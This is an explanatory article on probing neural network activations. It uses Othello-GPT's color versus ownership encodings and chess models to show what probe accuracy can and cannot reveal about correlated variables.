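# Correlated variables and what a probe of a neural network has found

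## Probes, Othello-GPT and the problem of correlated variables

A neural network turns an input into an output through intermediate lists of numbers called activations. These numbers get their meaning from training rather than from the network's designers, so researchers train probes to find out what they represent. A probe is a small classifier (or a regressor, if the variable is a quantity) that uses activations to predict a variable, such as the part of speech of a word or whether a square on a game board is empty. When a probe predicts a variable accurately, researchers usually conclude that the network encodes that variable.

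A probe can predict one variable from activations that encode a different, correlated one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained probes to predict whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Their more flexible probes succeeded, which suggested that the network encoded the colour of each disc. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that it encodes whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier probes' predictions were still correct, because a disc's colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If a disc is "mine" and Black is about to move, the disc is black, and a flexible probe can work this out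 from the activations.

### Activations, probes and interventions

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, here moves, and at every position in the sequence it carries along one vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. If x is the vector on entering a layer, A the contribution of the layer's attention heads (which bring in information from earlier positions) and M that of its multilayer perceptron (which works on one position at a time), the vector on leaving is

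x + A(x) + M(x + A(x)).

The residual stream is therefore a running total of everything the earlier parts have added to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes it as a shared channel through which the parts exchange information. That makes it a natural place to attach a probe.

A direction is a unit vector u in the space of possible activations. The coordinate of an activation x along u is the dot product u·x, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. If this coordinate is high whenever a certain square holds a disc of the player to move, and low whenever it holds one of the opponent's, then the coordinate encodes the ownership of that square. Researchers disagree about whether networks store all their variables as directions. Barez and colleagues find support for the claim that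 some variables are stored this way, but also a good number of counterexamples to the claim that all of them are.

A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations. For each Othello square, it computes three sums, one for each possible label, and a standard function turns them into probabilities. With 512 numbers in the residual stream and 64 squares, the probe needs 98,304 weights for the whole board. The nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues used computes a set of weighted sums, replaces every negative result with zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results. The extra step lets the probe compute things that are not present in the activations in ready-made form. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda's initial write-up of the ownership finding, notes that a powerful enough probe could even extract only the list of moves and work out the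 board from scratch.

Researchers score a probe by its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples not used to train it. Li and colleagues held out a random fifth of their labeled activations. Nanda and colleagues held out 1,000 whole games, which is a stricter test because neighboring positions in a game have nearly the same board. Both methods reveal whether a probe has merely memorized its examples, but not whether it relies on a correlated variable, because the held-out data come from games with the same rules and contain the same correlations.

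An intervention goes further than a probe. The experimenter changes the activations partway through a run, lets the remaining layers finish as usual, and observes the effect on the output. Li and colleagues altered activations until their probe's output indicated a different state for one chosen square. The network's predicted moves then closely matched the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

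### The rules of Othello

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs, two of each color, start on the center squares, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place each disc so that it and another of the player's discs are at opposite ends of a horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of one or more opposing discs. The player then flips every disc flanked in this way.

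Players alternate turns and may not pass if they have a legal move. A player with no legal move forfeits the turn, and the opponent moves again. The game ends when neither player can move.

Discs never leave the board or change squares, so a filled square stays filled. A glance at the list of moves is therefore enough to tell whether a square is occupied. It is much harder to tell which side of a disc faces up, because a single move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can flip many times in a game.

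### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence in a language of 60 words, one for every square except the four in the center, which are full from the beginning. The word for C4 records only that a disc was placed there, not its color or which discs it flipped. The input also doesn't indicate that C4 is next to C5. The network starts with random numbers for every word, so it has to learn any geometry from the games.

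Othello-GPT has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, put its size at 25.3 million parameters. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move from the moves so far. Because the moves were random, the exact next move can't be predicted, and the best strategy is to spread the probability over only the legal moves. Training therefore rewards the model for learning which moves are legal, but not which moves are good.

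The network's top prediction was illegal in 93.29% of cases before training and 0.01% after. Memorized games cannot explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues repeated the training without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate on the usual test games was still only 0.02%. They also trained a version on four fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and its error rate was higher, at 5.17%. Nanda and colleagues, and later Cao and colleagues, studied the version trained on random games.

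Which moves are legal depends on the discs on the board and whose turn it is, so a network that predicts legal moves this well must extract much of that information from the move list. It was unclear what form the information took in the network. Li and colleagues chose the labels that a person watching the game would choose.

### Color and ownership

Those labels (black, white and empty) make up the color encoding. The ownership encoding labels each square mine, theirs or empty, relative to the player to move. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses "current" and "opponent" for "mine" and "theirs", and calls the view egocentric. The first two moves of the sample game in the World Othello Federation's rules show the difference between the encodings. Black opens at C4 and flips the white disc on D4. White replies at C3 and flips D4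 back.

| Square | Start (Black to move) | After Black plays C4 (White to move) | After White plays C3 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | empty | black, theirs | black, mine |
| E5 | white, theirs | white, mine | white, theirs |
| D4 | white, theirs | black, theirs | white, theirs |

The disc on C4 stays black during White's move, but its label changes from "theirs" to "mine" because the turn passes to Black. The disc on D4 changes color twice and is labeled "theirs" throughout. As long as the turns alternate, a disc's ownership label changes exactly when a move leaves its color unchanged.

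The relation fits in one line. Let c be +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Ownership, with +1 for mine and −1 for theirs, is then

o = t × c,

and multiplying by t again gives c = t × o. Each variable is a recoding of the other with the help of the turn. The multiplication matters, because a weighted sum cannot perform it. A disc is black when "mine" and "Black to move" are both true or both false, and no weighted sum of those two facts follows that pattern. A nonlinear probe can manage it easily, and Nanda's guess was that the probe of Li and colleagues had done just this, extracting the turn and the ownership and combining them.

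Ownership is a useful way for a network to represent discs because the rules treat both players alike. If every disc changes color, Black's legal moves become White's, so a network that stores discs as mine or yours can use one procedure to find legal moves for both players. This argument came after the discovery, though, and on its own it would only make ownership the more likely candidate. Nanda and colleagues think the episode shows the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network by probing for whatever categories seem sensible to a person. The result has held up in *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), where linear probes again recovered mine, yours and empty from new networks of the same dimensions, some of them trained on games with altered rules.

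Nanda and colleagues assigned their labels by alternation, with black as "mine" at odd timesteps and white at even ones. When a player forfeits a turn, the other color moves twice in a row, and these labels are wrong for every disc on the board until another forfeit makes them correct again. The move lists in the game collection that Cao and colleagues used do not mark forfeits, so they replayed every game on a board to establish whose turn it was. "Mine by move number" and "mine by the rules" are thus a second pair of correlated variables, identical in any game without a forfeit.

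### Decoding, encoding and use

Asking what a probe has found involves three questions: whether the probe can decode the variable from the activations, whether the network encodes that variable or a recoding of it, and whether the network uses it to produce the output.

High accuracy on held-out data shows that a property can be decoded from the activations. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence, and Barez and colleagues warn against taking it as proof that the property is absent. In Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes for color did poorly on activations from which a nonlinear probe could recover the color almost perfectly. Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" among the claims that a probe can support, but they mean that the information is present, which is the same as saying that P can be decoded.

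Encoding is a narrower notion. Othello-GPT encodes ownership if its activations have a coordinate that follows ownership whoever is to move, so that later layers can read it with a weighted sum, while recovering color would take a further step. Nanda and colleagues concede that such judgments can be subjective. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear encoding of distance, or a linear encoding of the squared distance that appears in Newton's law. But a distance and its square always determine each other, so no input could separate them, whereas color and ownership determine each other only once the turn is known. Over a game, each color belongs sometimes to the player to move and sometimes to the opponent, so experiments can try to tell which variable the activations follow.

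A variable that a probe finds in the activations may be a by-product that no later layer uses. Interventions can test whether the network uses it, but they do not necessarily show which of two correlated variables the network is using. For example, changing a disc from black to white on black's turn also changes it from "mine" to "theirs". If the predicted moves then fit the new board, the network uses something that the intervention changed, but that could be either the disc's color or whose disc it is.

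A variable is identifiable when only one candidate fits the evidence. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) sets out formal versions of this idea, which specify which transformations of the learned variables would still give a network with the same output probabilities. Ruling out more of these transformations generally requires stronger assumptions. For the Othello board, the transformation to rule out is multiplication by t, and whether the evidence can rule it out depends on which positions the evidence comes from. A case from chess shows how the evidence can fall short. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess-playing language models also worked for mine and yours and failed for white and black. However, the readings it describes come from the periods in the game notation, where it is always White's turn.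 At those points "mine" and "white" are the same label, so a score from them alone fits both equally well.

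## What probe accuracy can and cannot determine

On the chess positions just described, a probe for "mine" and a probe for "white" must be equally accurate, whatever the network contains. This and several other limits on what accuracy can show follow from simple algebra, so they are known before anyone trains a probe.

### Relabeled variables

If each value of A matches exactly one value of B and vice versa, translating the answers of any probe for A into the matching values of B gives a probe for B that is right on exactly the same examples. In Othello positions with White to move, for instance, every black disc is "theirs" and every white disc is "mine". If a probe for disc color scores 97% on these positions, relabeling its answers gives a probe for "mine" and "theirs" that also scores 97%.

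This argument holds for any network, layer and number of examples, and for almost any type of probe. A linear classifier, for example, computes one weighted sum per label, so the translation only renames the sums and the new probe is still linear.

For quantities, a probe's results can depend on how the quantity is expressed. A distance and its square determine each other, but a linear probe for the squared distance does not become a linear probe for the distance, because a square root is not a weighted sum. The usual measure of error, the squared difference, also depends on the units, and is 10,000 times as large in centimeters as in meters. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, warn that a probe's loss depends on the scale and complexity of its target, so it may not reflect how much information the activations hold. They instead estimate mutual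 information (defined below), which stays the same under one-to-one recodings.

### Variables that nearly always agree

Now let A and B have the same set of labels but differ on a fraction e of the data. On the rest, any answer a probe gives is right for both variables or wrong for both. Its two accuracies can only come apart on the fraction e, so

|accuracy for A − accuracy for B| ≤ e.

"Mine by move number" and "mine by the rules" differ only after a forfeited turn. Suppose they differ on 4% of the labels and a probe scores 0.97 for "mine by move number". The probe's accuracies for the two variables can differ by at most 0.04, so its accuracy for "mine by the rules" is at least 0.93. No answer can be right for both variables where they differ, so the two accuracies add up to at most 2 − 0.04 = 1.96, which limits the accuracy for "mine by the rules" to 0.99.

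A probe that scores 0.97 on the move-number labels it was trained on could score as low as 0.93 or as high as 0.99 against the answers that the rules require. At 0.93, it matches the move number on every disputed label and makes all its mistakes elsewhere. At 0.99, all its mistakes fall on disputed labels, and it gives the answer that the rules require on three quarters of those, which makes it a better probe for the variable it was not trained on.

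Training a second probe doesn't solve this problem. The best linear probe for A loses at most e in accuracy when scored against B, and the best linear probe for B does at least as well. The same is true with A and B exchanged, so the best scores for the two variables also lie within e of each other. This holds for any family of probes. With e = 0.04 and 1,000 test examples, only 40 examples can distinguish A from B.

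Color and ownership labels differ much more often. If "black" counts as "mine", they differ on every disc whenever White is to move, which is about half the time. The bound therefore allows a large gap between their scores. Whether a gap appears depends on how the network stores the variables and on what the probe can compute.

### Recoding with a third variable

For an occupied square, write C for the color of the disc, P for the player to move and M for the ownership, each +1 or −1. These are the c, t and o of the previous section, so M = C·P and C = M·P. Suppose the network stores M and P, each as a coordinate of its own. There are four cases:

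| Ownership M | Player to move P | Color C | M + P | Absolute value of M + P, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (Black) | +1 (black) | 2 | +1 |
| +1 (mine) | −1 (White) | −1 (white) | 0 | −1 |
| −1 (theirs) | +1 (Black) | −1 (white) | 0 | −1 |
| −1 (theirs) | −1 (White) | +1 (black) | −2 | +1 |

The disc is white when exactly one of M and P is +1. Logicians call this pattern an exclusive-or, or XOR.

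A linear probe with weights a and b and a constant d answers "black" when aM + bP + d is positive and "white" when it is negative. To get both black discs right, it needs

a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0.

Adding these gives 2d > 0. To get both white discs right, it needs

a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0,

and adding these gives 2d < 0. The constant would have to be positive and negative at once, so no linear probe gets all four cases right. It can manage three, for example by answering "black" only when M + P − 1 is positive. If the four cases are equally common, that probe scores 75%.

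Nanda calls color "a pathological example for linear probes" because a disc's ownership coordinate changes sign every turn, even while the disc stays black. A probe for color has to give the same answer each turn, so it has no consistent signal to use.

The last column of the table matches the color in every row, so C = |M + P| − 1. A small network can compute this with ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The absolute value of z is ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and therefore

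C = ReLU(M + P) + ReLU(−M − P) − 1.

That takes two hidden units. Nanda and colleagues write the nonlinear probe without constant terms, but it can still distinguish black from white with four hidden units, using |M + P| as the score for black and |M − P| as the score for white. One of these scores is always 2 and the other is 0.

Calculating the color requires the turn (P) as well as ownership (M). If the activations contained ownership but no information about the turn, no probe could recover the color reliably, however powerful it was. So if a nonlinear probe does recover the color reliably, the activations must also contain information about the turn. This is unsurprising, because in a game without forfeits the number of moves so far determines whose turn it is.

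Now reverse the roles. If the network stores C and P, the same algebra gives M = |C + P| − 1, and ownership becomes the variable that a linear probe cannot read. A network might also store all three variables, each along its own direction. The predictions are:

| The network stores | Linear probe for color | Linear probe for ownership | Nonlinear probe for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and turn | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
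| Color and turn | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| All three | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Linear probes can show which of two correlated variables a network represents if the probe for one variable fails, but nonlinear probes cannot. The difference between the two linear probes' scores is therefore more informative than a high score from either.

### Could a network store all three?

*Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of very small networks, cites a 2024 observation by Marks that language models often have directions for the XOR of two variables. Storing the XOR seems wasteful, since a network can compute it from the other two variables. Not everyone could reproduce the result. In the discussion under Marks's post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one reader reported more than 90% accuracy on two separate variables but at most 75% on their XOR. A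 linear probe can reach 75% by predicting "true" whenever either variable is true. Another reader found that a small model, Pythia-70m, passed 75% only in its last layer, at training step 16,000.

One explanation in the same discussion is interference. If some attention heads help to write both variables, they may write one slightly differently when the other is present. A probe can detect this difference if it is systematic, even though the network doesn't use it. In Othello, a linear probe for color could then succeed by detecting a faint by-product of ownership and turn. Nobody in the discussion had tested the idea properly, but it's a reason not to treat two successful linear probes as evidence of two equally important variables.

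When accuracy doesn't show which of two correlated variables a probe has found, the strength of their signals may help. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation*, a linear readout can recover either a plain variable or its XOR with a second one, but the largest weight is 4 for the plain variable and about 13 for the XOR. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so a probe that could use either variable will tend to use the plain one.

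### When the turn never changes

If Black is to move in every position in the data, then P is always +1 and M = C. If White is always to move, M = −C. Variables are aliased if they match exactly, up to relabeling, on all the data used to fit a probe. By the relabeling argument, any given type of probe is equally accurate on each aliased variable. This holds whether or not the probe is linear, whichever layer it reads, and whichever of the three sets of variables the network stores.

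Collecting more positions of the same sort doesn't help. In discussing comparisons between models, *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) argues that if two features respond identically to every input in the range that researchers sample, researchers cannot tell them apart by taking more samples from that range. This part of the argument follows from logic alone. It is an open question how often features that respond almost identically cause trouble with ordinary text or images.

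Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart. The paper's practical example is sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, even a method with a mathematical guarantee cannot recover them separately. Color and ownership can be told apart by a change of turn.

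Training a probe only on positions where the same player is to move also leaves open how it will behave on other positions. For example, a network might store M and C equally strongly. If we train a linear probe on its activations with Black always to move, M and C are identical, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will weight them equally and compute a multiple of M + C. When White is to move, C = −M, so this sum is zero for every disc.

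If the network stores color at half strength, as C/2, the probe with the smallest weights computes a multiple of M + C/4. With White to move, M + C/4 equals 3M/4, so the probe follows ownership, even if the researcher labeled the training data "black" and "white". Neither behavior affects the probe's accuracy on held-out positions with Black to move.

### What the activations contain

A more general way to compare probes is to ask how much information the activations contain about a variable. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about a variable T, measured in bits, and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known. The mutual information between them is

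I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about T than the input does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that they contain exactly as much as the input sentence if different sentences always produce different activations, because the sentence could then, in principle, be recovered from its activations.

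They considered the condition mild, since two long lists of real numbers will hardly ever coincide. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved that it holds for standard transformer language models with smooth activation functions. With probability one, different inputs lead to different activations at the last token, both at random initialization and after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two inputs with the same activations. Someone could still build an exception on purpose, for instance by giving two words identical starting vectors.

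In Othello, the list of moves determines the whole board and whose turn it is. Where the theorem applies, the activations of a transformer that reads the moves therefore contain complete information about both color and ownership, even if its weights are random.

Mutual information is not evidence for one of the two variables over the other. If the activations R determine the turn, then C and M determine each other once R is known, so H(C | R) = H(M | R). Any difference between I(C; R) and I(M; R) then comes from H(C) and H(M), which depend on the games in the data and not on the network.

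Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, in terms of information, there is no difference between a network that encodes a property and a probe that learns to work it out. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. They concede that a network might make a property easier to extract, but they have no definition of ease.

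Their result applies to ideal probes, and real probes perform worse. When they estimated how much information about parts of speech the language model BERT adds to a simple word-by-word baseline, the estimate was negative for six of eleven languages, although the true quantity cannot be negative. A follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), replaces the ideal probe with one that learns from limited data. Under that definition, a large representation such as BERT's can make less information available than a simple one when examples are scarce.

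### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the kind of definition that Pimentel and colleagues were missing. Their first example is an intercepted coded message. In Shannon's theory of information, the coded message and its plain text contain the same information, since unlimited computation can turn one into the other. But a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text.

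The definition begins with a predictive family V, the set of all the predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor f takes an observation x and assigns a probability to every value y. Its loss is the average of −log f[x](y), which is low when f gives high probability to what actually happens. Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest loss that any member of V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) for the lowest loss without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

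I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, computation can increase it, as decoding the message does.

In the network that stores M and P, with the four cases equally common, an observer who hasn't seen the activations has one bit of uncertainty about color and one bit about ownership. A linear probe with large weights can bring the uncertainty about ownership as close to zero as one likes, but no linear probe can reduce the uncertainty about color. Across the four cases, C has no correlation with either M or P, so the lowest loss comes from setting both weights to zero and predicting 50% every time. The linear probe that got three cases out of four right doesn't do better by this measure, because the loss it adds in the fourth case is greater than the loss it saves in the other three. If V includes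 small ReLU networks, the usable information about color rises to one bit, and is again equal to the usable information about ownership.

In this example, the activations stay the same and only the family of probes changes. The truth of the statement "there is more usable information about ownership than about color" therefore always depends on the family of probes, which researchers choose.

### The assumption behind linear probes

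Comparing linear probes gives evidence about the network only if the network stores its variables so that weighted sums can read them, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Without this assumption, the failure of a linear probe for color shows little, because a later layer could compute the color from M and P and use it even if every linear probe for color failed on the earlier layer. The formula |M + P| − 1 needs only two ReLU units, and each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron that can do similar calculations.

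Nanda expects linear storage because networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can pick out any combination of variables stored as directions. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turn a similar idea into a theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Some parts of a transformer, including the final step that scores possible next tokens, read the residual stream linearly. If such a part reads a variable through the same weights w in every context, the information it reads must always lie along w. The proof is short because the theorem assumes much of what one would like to know. It covers variables that some part reads linearly, but it doesn't establish which variables those are.

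In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a multilayer perceptron in place of the usual linear final step. In some runs the network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. The network's nonlinear final step could extract the answer in both cases, so the linear probe's failure revealed the format of the information but not whether the network used it.

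Language models don't always store variables linearly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that they store all features this way "almost certainly false". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that, in several languages, recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes. The linear representation hypothesis is a reasonable starting point for a variable like ownership, but it needs other evidence in each case.

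Another argument for linear probes doesn't depend on how networks store information. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two models with the same behavior have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible affine map, which can stretch, rotate or shift them. A fair family of probes should not depend on which of the two models a researcher has. Linear probes with a constant term meet this requirement, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. But so do quadratic probes and higher-degree polynomials, and a quadratic probe can multiply M by P. The requirement therefore allows both probes that separate color from ownership and probes on which the two tie.

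## Rival probes on Othello-GPT

The first experiments on Othello-GPT compared linear and nonlinear probes only for the color of each disc. Ownership was added to the comparison a few months later, after one researcher trained separate probes for odd and even moves.

### Color probes in 2022

Li and colleagues trained color probes on the output of each layer of Othello-GPT and, for comparison, of a network of the same design with random weights. The table gives the probes' error rates, in percent, at five of the eight layers.

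| Network and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, linear | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Othello-GPT, linear | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Random weights, nonlinear | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Othello-GPT, nonlinear | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on the random network, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The gap was smaller for the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, where linear probes were wrong about 24% of the time and the best nonlinear probe 9.4%.

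The random network helps address the worry that the nonlinear probe was replaying the game by itself. A random network's activations also carry information about the moves, so a probe powerful enough to work out the board from any such information should have succeeded there too. It failed, so training must have put the board into a more accessible form. But training could have done this by storing colors or by storing ownership and whose turn it is, and this control doesn't distinguish between the two.

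Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". A network would produce these error rates if it stored colors in a nonlinear format, but also if it stored ownership and whose turn it is as directions, because color is then an exclusive-or of the two, which only the nonlinear probe can compute. A linear probe for ownership would have distinguished the two explanations, but nobody had thought of training one yet.

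### Odd and even moves

In March 2023, Nanda noticed neurons that responded on every other move and seemed to detect opposite colors on odd and even moves. This led Nanda to train one linear probe on odd moves, when Black plays, and another on even moves, when White plays. Both were trained on four million random games to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Nanda left out the first five and last five moves of each game because the network behaved strangely there. On the first move, for example, the residual stream vector is about 20 times as long as on any other. Nanda acknowledged that leaving out these moves made the task somewhat easier than the original one.

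Each probe was almost perfect on its own half of the moves. This counted against a nonlinear format for color, since there is no reason for such a format to become linear when the data is restricted to one player's turns. It didn't show which variable the network stored, because color and ownership determine each other within each half.

Nanda then ran the probe for odd moves on even moves without retraining it. Suppose that it has learned to answer "black" when a certain coordinate is high. Its answers for a black disc depend on what that coordinate follows:

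| The coordinate follows | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Color | "black" | "black" |
| Ownership | "black" | "white" |

If the coordinate follows color, the probe's answers remain correct on the even moves. If it follows ownership, they are wrong for every disc, and swapping "black" and "white" corrects them. The scores for the two variables had to be equal on the original moves, but on the even moves each answer about a disc can be right for only one variable, so a high score for one means a low score for the other.

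In a test on 100 games with about 5,000 positions, the swapped answers were right most of the time, though less often in the corners. Nanda also compared the weights of the two probes. In each probe, the difference between the weights for "black" and those for "white" gives a direction, and the two directions were nearly opposite.

The transfer also rules out two other possibilities. If the network kept one set of directions for positions where Black is to move and an unrelated set for positions where White is, each probe would do well on its own half of the positions but fail on the other, whether or not its labels were swapped. If the network stored color and ownership equally strongly, a probe with small weights trained on one half would read their sum, which is zero for every disc in the other half, so the transfer would fail again.

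A weaker color coordinate could still escape notice, because a probe that reads mostly ownership and a little color would also pass the test with its answers swapped. Training a linear color probe on odd and even moves together is the way to look for one. Ownership agrees with color on half of those moves and disagrees on the other half, so it helps little and the probe has to rely on color itself. Li and colleagues had already trained such a probe, and its error was at least 20%. Nanda's transfer result shows that the network has a coordinate for ownership, and the failed color probe makes a usable coordinate for color unlikely.

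Nanda reports that Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, predicted before the result that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Nanda learned of the discussion secondhand and only afterwards. Still, the disagreement shows that the outcome wasn't obvious, and a prediction made beforehand is better evidence for the linear account than an explanation fitted to the result. As Nanda describes it, Olah predicted that the representation was linear but did not name ownership as the variable.

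### Three probes, layer by layer

Nanda thought in hindsight it would have been cleaner to train one probe on all moves, with the labels changed according to the player. Nanda and colleagues did this later in 2023, in a paper that Wattenberg co-wrote, and compared the results with those of both color probes. The table gives the probes' accuracies in percent. A baseline that ignores the network and picks the most common label for each square at each move number scores 61.8%.

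| Activations | Linear, random network | Linear, color | Nonlinear, color | Linear, ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear color probe stays near 75% in every row after the first, while the linear ownership probe rises to 99.6%. A network that stores ownership and whose turn it is would be expected to produce this result. The nonlinear color probe reaches 98.7%, so judging by that probe alone, color would seem to be just as good a description.

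It is tempting to connect the 75% with the limit for an exclusive-or, since a linear probe can get three of the four combinations of ownership and turn right. The match is a coincidence. The limit applies to discs, but the score in the table also counts empty squares, which a linear probe can recognize easily. After move k of a full game, 60 − k of the 64 squares are empty. Averaged over moves 1 to 59, that is 30 squares, or 47% of the board. A probe that recognizes every empty square and tosses a coin for every disc would score

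0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.73.

A probe that recognized all the empty squares and reached the exclusive-or limit of 75% on discs would score about 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.75 ≈ 0.87 overall. The linear color probe scored 75% overall, so if it recognizes all the empty squares, it gets only about 53% of the discs right, which is hardly better than chance. By the same calculation, the best linear probe of Li and colleagues got about 62% of discs right. Both are well below the 75% that even a crude linear approximation could reach if the four combinations were cleanly available and equally common. One reason is that standard training minimizes loss and so, as in the earlier four-case example, favors predicting 50% every time.

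The columns of the table probably start at different points in the network, so the scores in the first row may not be comparable. In a separate test, Nanda and colleagues found that a probe on the input to the first layer could distinguish empty squares from filled ones only 76.8% of the time. A probe on the same vector could hardly assign three labels with the 90.9% accuracy shown for ownership. The nonlinear color score in the second row, 88.6%, is almost identical to the one Li and colleagues found for the output of the first layer. The ownership column therefore seems to begin with the output of the first layer and the color columns with its input. If so, the scores to compare for the first layer's output are 74.8% for linear color, 88.6% for nonlinear color and 90.9% for linear ownership.

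Shifting the ownership scores by one layer doesn't change the main result, and it makes the two successful probes easier to compare. The nonlinear color probe scores about two points lower than the linear ownership probe after the first layer and about one point lower in later layers. Although the nonlinear probe is more flexible, it may do slightly worse if it has to compute color from ownership and the turn, since combining them can introduce errors.

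The figures for the random network are harder to interpret. Always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time, so a trained probe should not score as low as 35%. Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 71% to 73% on a random network. That baseline is more believable, and compared with it, training the network gave the linear color probe almost no advantage.

### Other Othello networks and chess

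Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the comparison on networks that they trained themselves. For an eight-layer network, these were the accuracies of their linear probes, in percent:

| Layer | Color | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
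| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The close match with the earlier ownership scores also supports the idea that those scores begin after the first layer. More importantly, the result doesn't depend on one particular set of trained weights. Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, down to one layer with one attention head, which still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Ownership probes on the first layer did about equally well whether the network had one, four or eight layers, so the ownership coordinate starts to form early and doesn't require a deep network.

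The evidence from chess is less direct. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network to predict the next character in 16 million records of human games. Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece. They were right on 99.1% of squares for the 8-layer network and 99.6% for the 16-layer network, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights.

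Karvonen adopted the ownership labels from the Othello work and trained one group of probes on White's moves and another on Black's. Within each group, a piece's color determines whether it belongs to the player to move. The high scores show that the chess networks track the board, but they are equally consistent with the networks storing piece color or ownership. Testing the White-move probes on Black's moves, as Nanda did for Othello, could distinguish these possibilities.

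In the blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) wrote that the network distinguishes "my" pieces from "their" pieces, perhaps because it can then reuse one procedure for both players. This reason is plausible, but the 99.2% accuracy reported in the post can't confirm it unless a color probe is less accurate on the same positions.

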